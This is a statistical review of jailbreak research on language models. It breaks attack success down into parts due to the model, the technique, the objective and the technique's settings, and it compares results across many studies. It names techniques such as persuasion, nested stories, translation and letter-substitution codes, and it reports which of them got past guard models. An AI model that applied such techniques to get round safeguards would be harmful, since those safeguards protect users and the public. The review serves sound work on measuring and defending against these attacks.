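The grand mean is 0.268, and the three model means differ from it by −0.168, +0.204 and −0.036. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0713. Each model mean averages eight rates, so the sum of squares for models is 8 × 0.0713, or 0.570. The same calculation for the eight technique means, each an average of three rates, gives 0.494. The squared differences of all 24 rates from the grand mean add up to 1.511, which leaves 1.511 − 0.570 − 0.494, or 0.447, for the remainder.

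Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom (the number of values that can vary independently) gives the mean squares. Three models have two degrees of freedom, eight techniques have seven, and the remainder has 2 × 7, or 14. Subtracting the remainder's mean square, much as in the three-way formulas, then gives the components:

σ²(m) = (0.2852 − 0.0319) / 8 = 0.0317

σ²(t) = (0.0705 − 0.0319) / 3 = 0.0129

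σ²(mt,e) = 0.0319

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.570 | 2 | 0.2852 | 0.0317 | 41% |
| Technique | 0.494 | 7 | 0.0705 | 0.0129 | 17% |
| Remainder | 0.447 | 14 | 0.0319 | 0.0319 | 42% |

Taking square roots expresses the components in percentage points. A typical model differs from the average by about 18 points and a typical technique by about 11. A typical pairing differs by another 18 points from the value expected from its model and technique alone. Adding the unchanged requests as a ninth technique changes the shares only slightly, to 41%, 20% and 39%.

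### How much of the remainder is interaction

Some of the remainder must be chance, because another 50 objectives, or a second run on the same 50, would have given somewhat different rates. If a cell's true success rate is p, a sample of 50 objectives gives its observed rate a variance of p(1 − p)/50, which averages about 0.0027 over the 24 cells. Such sampling adds at most this much to the remainder, because an objective that is easy for every technique on every model raises all 24 rates together, which leaves the remainder unchanged. At least 0.029 of the 0.0319 therefore comes from something else, presumably mostly interaction between model and technique.

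The limit doesn't cover luck that affects a whole cell. For example, the examples technique puts the same 20 examples before every request, and those 20 may happen to suit one model. Nguyen and colleagues ran the complete experiment only once, so their results don't show how much a different set of examples would change the rates.

Two cells, both on Vicuna, account for almost a third of the remainder's sum of squares. The main effects predict a 73% success rate for persuasion on Vicuna, but it succeeded on all 50 objectives. They predict 58% for the nested story, but its actual rate was 32%. The nested story was the most successful technique on Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B but only seventh of the eight on Vicuna. Switching to the logit scale would not remove a change in ranking like this, so the interaction isn't just a by-product of Vicuna's higher average.

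Some of the interaction probably comes from how the techniques work. Rewriting uses the target model to rephrase the request and check for refusals, so the attacker is different for each model, and the technique depends on how well that model does both jobs. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of objectives with Vicuna, 4% with Qwen3-8B and none with Llama 2.

### The same grid under two other judges

The study also scored the techniques using keyword matching and a classifier. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The classifier, which earlier researchers had trained on human preferences between pairs of responses, gives each response a risk score. The same calculation with the success rates from these two methods gives very different shares.

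| Judge | Mean success rate | Model | Technique | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 68.3% | 0.0423 (33%) | 0.0572 (44%) | 0.0301 (23%) |
| Trained classifier | 20.0% | 0.0031 (5%) | 0.0482 (78%) | 0.0108 (17%) |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT criteria | 26.8% | 0.0317 (41%) | 0.0129 (17%) | 0.0319 (42%) |

A red team that relied on the classifier would conclude that jailbreak success depends almost entirely on the technique and that the three models are about equally safe. If it used the Qwen3 judge instead, it would conclude that the model matters more than the technique, and that the pairing of technique and model matters as much as the model.

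Translation shows how this can happen. Across the three models, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases under keyword matching (96.0%), 94 under the classifier (62.7%) and 4 under the Qwen3 judge (2.7%). The researchers read the 50 final Vicuna responses that the classifier's scorer had picked out and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response passes keyword matching because it contains no refusal phrase, but it gives the attacker nothing. Because all three models failed to refuse translated requests, translation appears to be a strong technique on every model under keyword matching, but appears ineffective on all three under the Qwen3 judge.

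Translation is only part of the explanation. Without it, technique's share falls from 44% to 40% under keyword matching, from 78% to 64% under the classifier and from 17% to 7% under the Qwen3 judge. It raises the share under the first two because it does unusually well there, and under the Qwen3 judge because it does unusually badly. Refinement also contributes much to the classifier's 78%, since it averaged 46% and no technique other than these two passed 22%. With both removed, the classifier's shares are 26% for the model, 27% for the technique and 47% for the remainder.

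Which judge is stricter depends on the technique. The nested story never succeeded under the classifier but succeeded in 37.3% of cases under the Qwen3 judge, while translation succeeded far more often under the classifier. Part of the gap may come from how each procedure handled multiple responses. Keyword matching counted an objective as a success if any response passed, the classifier was applied only to the response that a separate scorer had selected, and the Qwen3 judge's highest score was used. The disagreement alone doesn't establish which judge is right. The ranking of the models is more stable, with Vicuna the most vulnerable and Llama 2 the least under all three judges.

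In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had the three small models rate the general quality of answers from 1 to 10. Padding an answer without adding information raised Llama 2's rating by 0.18 points and Vicuna's by 0.21, but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 0.28. The models were rating ordinary answers rather than judging jailbreaks, but the results suggest that switching language-model judges could favor techniques that produce long responses.

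### What three models can support

The estimate for models is the least precise of the three because, with only three models, it has two degrees of freedom. If model effects follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the model mean square runs from about 0.27 to 40 times the estimate. If the remainder is treated as known, the model component lies between about 0.006 and 1.4. The upper figure is impossible because proportions cannot have a variance above 0.25, so the data put almost no upper limit on the component.

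Dropping one model at a time shows the same weakness more plainly. These are the shares under the Qwen3 judge:

| Models in the grid | Model | Technique | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 41% | 17% | 42% |
| Without Llama 2-7B | 28% | 23% | 49% |
| Without Vicuna-7B | 22% | 46% | 33% |
| Without Qwen3-8B | 58% | 4% | 39% |

Technique's share ranges from 4% to 46%, depending on which model is left out. Without Vicuna, technique would appear to be the largest source. The remainder varies least, from 33% to 49%, so a sizable interaction seems the safest conclusion from this grid.

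An F test, which compares each mean square with the remainder's, supports the same conclusion. The ratio is 8.9 for models, well above the 3.7 needed for significance at the 5% level, and 2.2 for techniques, below the 2.8 needed. Under the Qwen3 judge, the data therefore do not rule out that the eight techniques are equally strong on average over models like these, though they could still differ greatly on any one model.

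### Unequal budgets

The grid compares techniques at different levels of effort. Rewriting allowed up to 25 responses from the target for each objective, while the nested story allowed one. The two searches also ended with one response, but after a long optimization. More tries mean more chances to succeed, so the technique component reflects differences in effort as well as in the techniques themselves.

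The number of attempts each technique gets can also affect the interaction. In a follow-up on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues gave the nested story five responses instead of one and cut rewriting from five separate searches to one. The nested story's success rate rose from 32% to 66% and rewriting's fell from 64% to 16%, turning a 32-point lead for rewriting into a 50-point lead for the nested story. Rewriting lost starting points as well as responses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of responses.

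The follow-up casts doubt on whether the original grid revealed a lasting weakness in Vicuna. In that grid, the nested story beat rewriting on Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B but lost to it on Vicuna, which seemed to show clearly that different techniques suit different models. Under the new settings, the nested story leads on Vicuna too. The researchers did not rerun the other two models, so the new pairwise leads can't be compared fairly across models.

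Repeating a request can raise the success rate even without a jailbreak technique. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 a hundred times, using the default randomness setting in Ollama, the software that ran the model. With one response per request, none had succeeded under any judge. With a hundred, keyword matching counted 100% of the requests as successes, the classifier 80% and the Qwen3 judge 50%. In an informal manual check, about 42% succeeded. Some of the passing responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Still, the 50% rate under the Qwen3 judge was higher than any of the eight techniques reached on Llama 2 under that judge.

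Qwen3-30B, the judge, also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided the refinement technique, so its scores may be biased in favor of these two techniques. Persuasion had the highest average score under this judge. The researchers have not checked Qwen3-30B's scores against human labels, and they say the code for rescaling scores and selecting responses still needs verification.

Here, "model" includes settings as well as design and training. Llama 2 and Vicuna ran at a temperature (the setting for randomness in word choice) of 0.8, and Qwen3-8B ran at 0.6. The study did not vary design, training and settings separately, so the 41% cannot be attributed to any one of them.

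### What averaging over objectives hides

The shares describe variation among 24 success rates, not among the 1,200 verdicts behind them. Most of the variation in those verdicts is between objectives tested with the same technique on the same model. Under the Qwen3 judge, it makes up about 68% of the total sum of squares. Some of it arises because certain objectives are hard in general or hard for particular techniques and models, and some is chance. The published averages are not enough to separate these sources.

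The objective's share could be large. Prompts had a 50% share in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, although each prompt included a technique as well as an objective. Including objectives in the decomposition would reduce the shares of techniques, models and pairings.

### Other partial decompositions

No full three-facet study is available to check these figures, but two regression analyses cover other parts of the design. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,812 attacks on five open-weight models, three from Mistral and two from the GLM family. The researchers varied the instructions to the attacking model, using templates from five organizations, three risk domains and three levels of detail. Every attack used the same refinement technique, and one language model judged all the responses.

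On the logit scale, the variance was 0.074 between target models, 0.046 between risk domains and 0.021 between instruction templates. With the conventional residual of 3.29 included, these three make up only about 4% of the total. This share is not comparable with the 41% above, because the residual here is for single attempts, whereas each rate in the other grid averages 50 verdicts. It is more useful to compare the variances within the study, where the variance between risk domains was more than half that between models. However, the domain estimate rests on only three domains, and the template estimate excludes whatever the regression had already attributed to the templates' examples and definitions of harm.

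Because only one technique was used, the 0.074 also combines general differences between models with each model's particular weakness to refinement. The regression has no interaction terms, though it probably needs some, judging by the raw rates. From the broadest to the most specific instructions about harm to people's autonomy, success fell from 23.8% to 9.7% on an early seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, but only from 26.6% to 21.4% on a later, larger one.

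The other analysis, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), does estimate interactions, but for prompt injection, a related attack in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. The "surface" is where the planted text enters. Averaged over models, the surface contributed almost no variation, but the interaction between model and surface was much larger, and letting the surface's effect differ between models greatly improved the fit of a logistic regression. The interaction between the model and the injected task was larger still. In that study, as in the grid of eight jailbreaks, a method's average success was a poor guide to its success on a particular model. The result for tasks also suggests that jailbreak results could contain a second large interaction, between model and objective, which cannot be seen in Nguyen and colleagues'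 data because they are averaged over objectives.

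## How much depends on the objective

The grid of eight techniques does not show how much success varies between objectives. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the most direct estimate, having tested the same 100 objectives repeatedly against different safeguards. In its main experiment, the objective accounted for 69% of the variance that remained after controlling for the safeguard. The figure was 50% on a second model and 39% with a second technique.

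### The same 100 objectives behind seven safeguards

The objectives were the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model with weak safety training. The researchers wanted a weak target because a fair number of attacks had to succeed for any pattern in the successes to be visible.

The researchers attacked the model without safeguards, then with each of seven safeguards in turn. One safeguard was a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or harmful. The others included text filters, probes that read the target's internal activity, and a standing instruction that encourages refusal. The main technique was a genetic search that recombines stock framing sentences around the request. The researchers ran the search three times independently for each combination, for a total of 8 × 100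 × 3, or 2,400, attempts.

The researchers then fitted a logistic model with a random effect for each objective:

logit Pr(success) = α(d) + u(i)

Here α(d) is how easily attacks get past safeguard d, and u(i) is how easily objective i succeeds whatever the safeguard. The estimated standard deviation of u(i) is 2.73 logits, which gives a variance of 7.45. With the conventional residual of 3.29, the objective's share is

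7.45 / (7.45 + 3.29) = 0.69

A standard deviation of 2.73 logits is large. If jailbreaks succeeded half the time on the average objective, they would succeed about 94% of the time on an objective one standard deviation easier and about 6% of the time on an objective one standard deviation harder.

The repeated runs allow a check that doesn't rely on the 3.29. Against the bare model, the successes and failures in the three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. If two runs have the same success rate and are correlated only because they share objectives, their correlation equals the objective's share of the variance in single verdicts. That share is then about 62% on the probability scale.

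The researchers examined whether different safeguards fail on the same objectives. Excluding the guard model, the results for pairs of safeguards had an average correlation of 0.585. Adjusting for how often each objective succeeded against the bare model reduced this to 0.171, a drop of 71%. Most of the correlation therefore came from some objectives being easier than others, rather than from weaknesses the safeguards shared.

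The logistic model predicts an average correlation of 0.487 for the same pairs, somewhat below the actual 0.585. It assumes that the objective matters equally under every safeguard, but the guard model blocked nearly everything regardless of the objective. The 69% therefore combines cases with and without the guard model, and may understate the objective's share in those without it.

### A second model and a second technique

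The 69% comes from one technique on one model, so it has the "problem of one" that Brennan describes. An objective may have succeeded often because models in general answer it readily, because it suits the genetic search, or because Vicuna has weak safeguards against it. The variance of 7.45 combines all of these effects, including the objective's interactions with the technique and the model. The total also contains no variance between models or techniques, which would lower the objective's share in a broader study. For both reasons, the 69% is not comparable with the 41% for models and 17% for techniques in the grid of eight techniques.

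The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 2-7B, which has stronger safety training. They also tested Vicuna again with a second technique, in which an attacking model rewrites its prompt based on the target's replies. The last two standard deviations in this table are calculated from the published shares.

| | Success against the bare model | Standard deviation of objectives (logits) | Objective's share, logit scale | Correlation between runs |
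|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, Vicuna-7B | 74% | 2.73 | 69% | 0.62 |
| Genetic search, Llama 2-7B | 15% | 1.81 | 50% | 0.30 |
| Rewriting by an attacker, Vicuna-7B | 22% | 1.45 | 39% | 0.30 |

On Llama 2, the three correlations between runs were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, so the average of 0.30 is imprecise. With only about 15 successes per 100 objectives, the correlation changes a lot when a few objectives switch between success and failure. Luck may also have played a larger part in each run. The search almost reached the limit set by its scoring rule on Vicuna but stopped well short of it on Llama 2. Adjusting for difficulty removed only 34% of the correlation between safeguards on Llama 2, and 48% under the second technique. The researchers conclude that the objective's share depends on the test conditions.

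The second technique used far fewer candidate prompts, a median of 24 per objective against 720 for the genetic search. That could explain its lower success rate against the bare model, but not why the guard model let through 19% of its attempts and only 3% of the genetic search's. The guard recognized the genetic search's prompts, which were built from framing sentences, as jailbreaks. In the second technique, an attacking model reworded the request itself, often into something the guard classified as benign. 55 attempts got past the guard only with the second technique, and 6 only with the genetic search. A red team that had run only the genetic search would have concluded that nearly all 100 objectives were unachievable with the guard in place.

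The counts for the bare model suggest that objectives that are easy under one technique tend to be easy under the other, but only moderately so. The second technique succeeded in 67 of its 300 attempts, and the genetic search succeeded in 61 of the 67 matching attempts, compared with about 50 expected by chance. The correlation is only 0.21, partly because neither technique reproduces its own results perfectly. Dividing by √(0.62 × 0.30), where 0.62 and 0.30 are the two techniques' correlations between runs, corrects for this and gives a correlation of about 0.5 between the objectives' success probabilities under the two techniques. This estimate is rough, since the second technique's correlation between runs varied from 0.18 to 0.40, and the gap in success rates also lowers it. Still, it suggests that a good part of the 69% is an interaction between objective and technique.

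### Could errors in grading explain the result?

A language model graded the responses with the StrongREJECT criteria, judging each distinct response five times and taking the majority verdict. Two separate sets of judgments on identical responses correlated at 0.93, so most of the disagreement between runs came from the attack rather than the grader. Pairs of single calls with identical input gave different verdicts 4.7% of the time.

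Consistent grading mistakes are a bigger worry, because a grader that always misjudges the same objective in the same way creates what looks like a real difference between objectives. A second grader agreed with the first only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.33 to 0.59 on Vicuna. The first grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and the second counted 167 of those as successes. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have lowered measured success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

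One of the researchers then labeled 618 responses, deliberately including many hard cases, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The researcher counted 494 successes, compared with 402 in the automated labels. On 80 responses picked at random from those where the grader's five judgments were unanimous, the researcher agreed with the grader 63 times. Using the human labels where they existed lowered the correlation between runs only from 0.620 to 0.594. The large share for objectives therefore seems robust to these errors, although the evidence is limited because one author did all the labeling.

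### Prompts written by people

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, prompts accounted for about 50% of the variance left after the regression's fixed effects, which is close to these figures. The paper tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, all well behind the current frontier.

The objective's true share could be higher or lower than 50%. Each of the 726 prompts came from one of 26 red teamers, who chose a request, picked a strategy such as role play or persuasion, and wrote the text. The regression removes the average effect of each strategy, but the 50% still includes the effects of how skillfully the red teamer applied the strategy and how well it suited the request. The regression also removes the average effect of the topic, which is part of the objective. To measure the true share, the red teamers would have had to try each request under several strategies.

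Chance may also inflate the prompt variance. Each model answered each prompt once, and about 16 people rated the answer. A response that was harmful by chance therefore counts as about 16 observations, and the regression may attribute its harmfulness to a lasting property of the prompt.

### Why some objectives are easier

Studies that apply item response theory to safety benchmarks use "difficulty" to mean how hard it is for a model to respond safely. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, call a request difficult if even relatively safe models tend to answer it unsafely, so a difficult request in this sense is an easy objective for an attacker.

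Requests differ not only in difficulty but also in discrimination, which is how sharply they separate safer models from less safe ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated the discrimination of each item in eight benchmarks, using up to 192 models, including closed ones from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark. In generalizability theory, this appears as an interaction between model and objective, because some requests separate models by general safety while others hardly do. Most of these benchmarks use requests without jailbreaks, so the item values may not hold under attack.

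The severity of the harm has its clearest effect on plain requests. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe responses to plain requests ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, the range narrowed, from 14.78% for child sexual exploitation to 22.66% for intellectual property. Violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, which had the lowest rates for plain requests, had the largest increases, of about 15 and 14 percentage points. Maple and colleagues' explanation is that jailbreaks can have the most effect where models refuse plain requests most often.

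Developers may also train harder against some topics than others. On 10 of the 12 models in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), attacks succeeded more often for both cybercrime and fraud than for misinformation or requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The study suggests that safety training may cover the last two topics more heavily. But the prompts in some categories may have looked more obviously harmful, or the judge may have scored the categories differently. With about 80 prompts per category, each success rate is uncertain by up to 11 percentage points either way.

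For some objectives, attacks fail because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. A small model might comply with a technical request but get the answer wrong, and a strict judge would then record a failed attack even though no safeguard had blocked it. Other objectives need no expertise. The MLCommons rules treat hateful or defamatory text as harmful in itself, so an attack succeeds if the model writes it.

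Success also seems to depend on how specific the request is. *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports success rates of 97.5% to 100% for cybercrime on six small open-weight models, but below 45% for misinformation and harassment on all but one. It links the gap to the amount of concrete detail in the request. A specific request may be easier for the model to answer, and it gives the judge something definite to look for.

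Finally, if a list of harmful requests includes one that isn't really harmful, that request will look like an easy objective because models have no reason to refuse it.

The definition of success can change which objectives count as easy. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, illegal activities had the lowest rate of unsafe responses under attack among seven categories (18.27%), but the highest rate of violations that someone could readily act on (13.28%).

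### Harm categories on frontier models

Papers often break results down by harm category, which is the easiest way to compare objectives. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides an unusually large breakdown for three of Anthropic's Claude models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories. It tested all three models with two techniques, a tree search that refines prompts using the target's replies and a single persuasive rewording. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

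This table pools the two techniques and gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. Some cells are calculated from the published counts.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social | 5.5 | 4.4 | 12.6 |
| Privacy | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Physical safety | 4.2 | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| Criminal and economic | 8.2 | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Information and politics | 3.5 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
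| Content and culture | 5.5 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| Intellectual property | 2.1 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| Advice and decisions | 3.8 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| Child safety | 10.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

The mean-square method used for the grid of eight techniques can also split the variance among these 30 rates, with categories in place of techniques. The model accounts for about 34% of the variance, the category for 11%, and the remainder for 55%. Random variation in which attempts succeeded can explain only a small part of that remainder, because most rates are based on more than a thousand attempts. The category's main effect isn't statistically significant, since its F ratio is 1.6 and the threshold is 2.5. On these models, there is little sign that some categories are easier in general, and much clearer evidence that each model has its own weak categories. For example, Opus 4.8 is much weaker on cybersecurity than the other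 two, while Fable 5.1 is weakest on criminal and economic requests.

These shares are based on only three models, all from one developer. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so some of the apparent differences between targets could come from the attacker.

Results from other studies differ on how much the category matters. Under one attack in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), crimes and illegal activities had the highest success rate of the top-level categories on all seven open-weight models, ranging from 0.3% to 25.9%. On each model, the odds of success were two to three times those for harm and misuse. The gap between the two categories ranges from 0.2 to 14.7 percentage points but is fairly constant in logits, so the interaction between category and model is large on the probability scale and small on the logit scale. The ranking of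 subcategories varied more between models. Misuse of code was the most successful subcategory on Olmo but ranked in the middle on Apertus-8B.

A very strong technique can make the objective's category almost irrelevant because it succeeds on nearly all objectives. *Safety Paradox* (2026) describes an attack with uniformly high success across seven categories on six of the seven frontier models it tested, all except GPT-5. *MultiBreak* (2026) tests multi-turn attacks and found that success across five models ranged from about 60% in the most resistant fine-grained categories to at least 79% in the least resistant.

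### Variation within a category

Most of the variation between objectives probably lies within categories. Franco found that 45.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded in the subcategory of psychological manipulation, compared with 9.5% in its parent category, advice and decisions. On Opus 4.8, the rate was 26.7% for phishing and ransomware and 9.2% for cybersecurity as a whole. These are among the most extreme of the 165 combinations of subcategory and model, so they probably overstate the typical spread, but averages over ten categories clearly omit large differences between subcategories.

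In the MLCommons results, differences between the eleven hazards account for at most about 4% of the variance in single verdicts on plain requests, and about 0.4% under attack. These shares are small partly because Maple and colleagues favored requests that most screening models had handled safely, and errors by their automated judge may have reduced the differences further. The remaining 96% or more includes differences between models and chance, as well as differences between individual requests.

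*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* allows a cleaner comparison. After adjustment for the other fixed effects, the average log-odds were −1.13 for disinformation, −1.78 for illegal activities and −1.64 for unethical behavior. The variance between these three topic averages is about 0.12, and some of it is estimation error. The variance between prompts on the same topic was 3.67, roughly thirty times as large. Part of the 3.67 comes from differences in strategy and wording, so the ratio for objectives alone would be smaller. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, most of the variance was likewise between questions on the same subject.

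If this holds generally, testers can learn little about a category from a handful of requests. Suppose a report gives success rates for fraud and weapons, each based on five requests. The difference could easily come from which requests the testers picked. A red team could also cover every category in its usage policy and still get an unreliable overall rate if it had only a few requests in each.

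A small variance between categories can still matter when a test covers few of them. If a red team tests 100 prompts from three randomly chosen categories, the variances above imply that categories contribute 0.12/3, or 0.04, to the variance of the average on the logit scale. Prompts contribute 3.67/100, which is also about 0.04. Adding prompts from the same three categories would reduce only the prompts' contribution. A team that tests every category in its policy can treat categories as fixed, so the error comes from the choice of prompts within them.

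Broad coverage also matters because the choice of categories can change which model looks safer. In a test restricted to cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 would have looked far safer than Opus 4.8, with a jailbreak success rate of 1.2% against 9.2%. Across all ten categories, Fable 5.1 was less safe, at 8.2% against 5.8%.

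## How much depends on the technique

In Nguyen and colleagues' grid of eight techniques and three small models, the technique accounted for anywhere from 17% to 78% of the variation in success rates, depending on the judge. Each technique ran in one setting, so those shares also mix two sources. With a single setting per technique, what an analyst estimates as the technique component is really

σ²(t) + σ²(s:t)

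Here σ²(t) is the variance between techniques, each averaged over its possible settings, and σ²(s:t) is the variance between settings of the same technique. The variance measured across a large grid of techniques is the sum of the two. Only studies that run one technique in many settings show how much of that sum could come from the settings.

### Seventeen techniques on nine older models

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 techniques on nine models with 160 questions, ten in each of 16 categories of violation. The design crosses technique, objective and model, but the models are now outdated. Five are small open models (Vicuna-7B, ChatGLM3-6B and the smallest versions of Llama 2, 3 and 3.1), and the other four are GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and DeepSeek-V3. Twelve of the techniques ran on all nine models. The other five ran only on the small open models because they need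 more access than a closed model allows.

The paper publishes success rates averaged over the questions, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo. The mean-square method from the eight-by-three grid splits the 108 rates of the twelve complete techniques like this (rounded):

| Techniques included | Model | Technique | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 36% | 30% | 33% |
| Without the three weakest | 60% | 15% | 25% |

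The technique component for all twelve techniques is 0.035, so a typical technique differs from the average by about 19 percentage points. The differences between techniques are clearly significant (F ratio of 9.2), unlike in the smaller grid under the Qwen3 judge. But technique's share depends on which techniques the researchers included. Without the three weakest, it falls by half (second row). Those three encode the request or translate it into Zulu, and they averaged 16% to 30%, while the strongest, an automated search that starts from a human-written jailbreak, averaged 87%.

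Those three techniques did worse than plain questions, which succeeded 42% of the time on average. In six categories, including political activities and adult content, plain questions succeeded at least 78% of the time, and the average jailbreak lowered the rate. A technique's average in this study therefore reflects how often it causes a request to fail that would have worked without it, as well as how often it makes a failing request succeed.

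The published averages don't allow a separate estimate for the 160 questions, but they suggest that some techniques work better for some objectives than for others. On Llama 3.1, translation into Zulu did better on terrorist content than the strongest technique overall, a search that leaves the original question in the prompt. Chu and colleagues suggest that, in the most severe categories, the model's safeguards react to specific English phrases, which translation removes.

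The ranking of techniques also depends on the defenses around the model. With eight external defenses running together, the strongest technique's average success rate fell from 87% to 0%. The other techniques that start from well-known jailbreak prompts also fell to 0%. Two techniques in which an attacking model writes new prompts still succeeded 16% and 19% of the time, and one that rewords the request succeeded 36% of the time.

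### Settings of a single technique

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, looked inside two techniques. (Carsten Maple also led the MLCommons benchmark.) Their position paper argues that authors usually publish a technique's rate in one setting, or a few, although the technique is really a family of attacks with adjustable parts. They propose two measures to report alongside the best rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the relative drop from the best setting to the average one:

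VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

The measure of how much success varies across settings is 0 if every setting works equally well and approaches 1 if only one works. Union Coverage is the share of objectives that succeed in at least one tested setting.

The first technique was refinement, which the researchers tried with three templates for the attacking model and one, two or three rounds of revision. In the second, the attacker uses examples to teach the target model a letter-substitution code, then makes the request in that code. The researchers tested every combination of six values for the number of letters left unchanged and six for the number of examples. All the targets were small open-weight models, which the researchers tested on 100 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark.

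| Technique and model | Settings | Best | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Refinement, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Letter code, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Letter code, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Letter code, Llama 3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

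In the Mistral-7B case, the best setting of the letter code succeeded on 81 of the 100 requests. The VSM of 0.803 means that the average setting lost about 80% of that success, so it succeeded on only about 16% of requests (81 × (1 − 0.803)). Yet every request succeeded in at least one of the 36 settings. Reporting only the 81% would therefore overstate the average setting's success rate fivefold and leave out the 19 requests that an attacker could get answered by trying the other settings.

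Most of the 81% may come from Mistral-7B's weak safeguards rather than from the code. Of the 36 settings tested, the best leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the prompt still includes the lesson on the code but the request itself is in plain text. The six settings that do this average 66% and together succeed on 95 of the 100 requests. The other 30 settings, which replace letters, average 6%, and the best of them reaches 28%. A success rate for plain requests without the lesson would settle whether weak safeguards explain most of the result, but the study doesn't report one.

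VSM also depends on which settings go into the average. Dropping the three harshest values for the number of unchanged letters, where the code seldom works, would lower it from 0.80 to 0.65 without changing the attack or the model. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ask authors to state the distribution of settings behind the mean. In generalizability theory, treating settings as random requires a population to draw them from, and an evenly spaced grid is only one possible choice of population.

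Union Coverage grows with every setting added, partly because each setting is another try. With three rounds, the three refinement templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests against Mistral-7B, and at least one of them succeeded on 88%. If their successes had been independent, that figure would have been 1 − (0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31), or 93%. So the 88% doesn't show that the templates complement each other, as the paper claims they do. The researchers would have needed to compare it with the combined result of three runs of the same template.

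The paper responds to the objection that the best setting is the right one to report because attackers will use it. It agrees that the best rate meaningfully summarizes the strongest single setting, but argues that attackers can also combine settings, which only the union covers. This seems right about attackers, but it supports reporting the union much more than the mean, since few attackers would use a setting they knew to be poor.

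Even with these reservations, a technique's settings can matter about as much as the choice of technique. The success rate has a standard deviation of 24 points across the 36 settings of the letter code on Mistral-7B, and 18 points across the nine settings of refinement. In JailbreakRadar, the standard deviation across techniques on a given model is about 27 points, which already includes any variation due to settings. The number of rounds accounts for 88% of the variation between the refinement settings and the wording of the template for 9%, so much of that variation reflects differences in effort.

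Small implementation details can have similar effects. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, had AI agents reproduce 30 published attacks. The mean difference between the reproduced and published success rates was only 0.26 points, but individual attacks ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. For five attacks, the researchers also compared a version built from the paper's text alone with one that drew on the original code. Using the code raised the mean success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%, and one attack gained 49 points. The researchers attributed the gains to defaults and formatting that the papers leave out, rather than to any new mechanism. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, tested seven small open models and found that adding or removing a short standard instruction could significantly change how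 harmful the responses to the same attack were.

Published comparisons put older techniques at a disadvantage when researchers tune their new technique over many settings but test older ones in a single setting. The new technique can then win even if both would do equally well with equal tuning.

### Why techniques are hard to sample

A variance component for techniques describes a population of techniques, but it's unclear which one. Chu and colleagues cite repositories that list over 200 published attacks, from which they chose 17 they considered representative. Even a complete list of published attacks would leave out those that people keep private or haven't invented yet.

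Researchers also don't agree on what counts as one technique. *Jailbreak Foundry* counts 30 attacks, but these include four pairs of variants from the same papers, so the count could equally be 26. If the 36 settings of the letter code counted as separate techniques, they would outnumber everything else in either collection. Some techniques also build on others. In JailbreakRadar, four of the automated techniques start from existing jailbreak prompts. The human-written prompts almost never worked on Llama 3 and 3.1, and neither did an attack by a model fine-tuned on such prompts. Twelve techniques with this much in common provide less information than twelve independent ones would.

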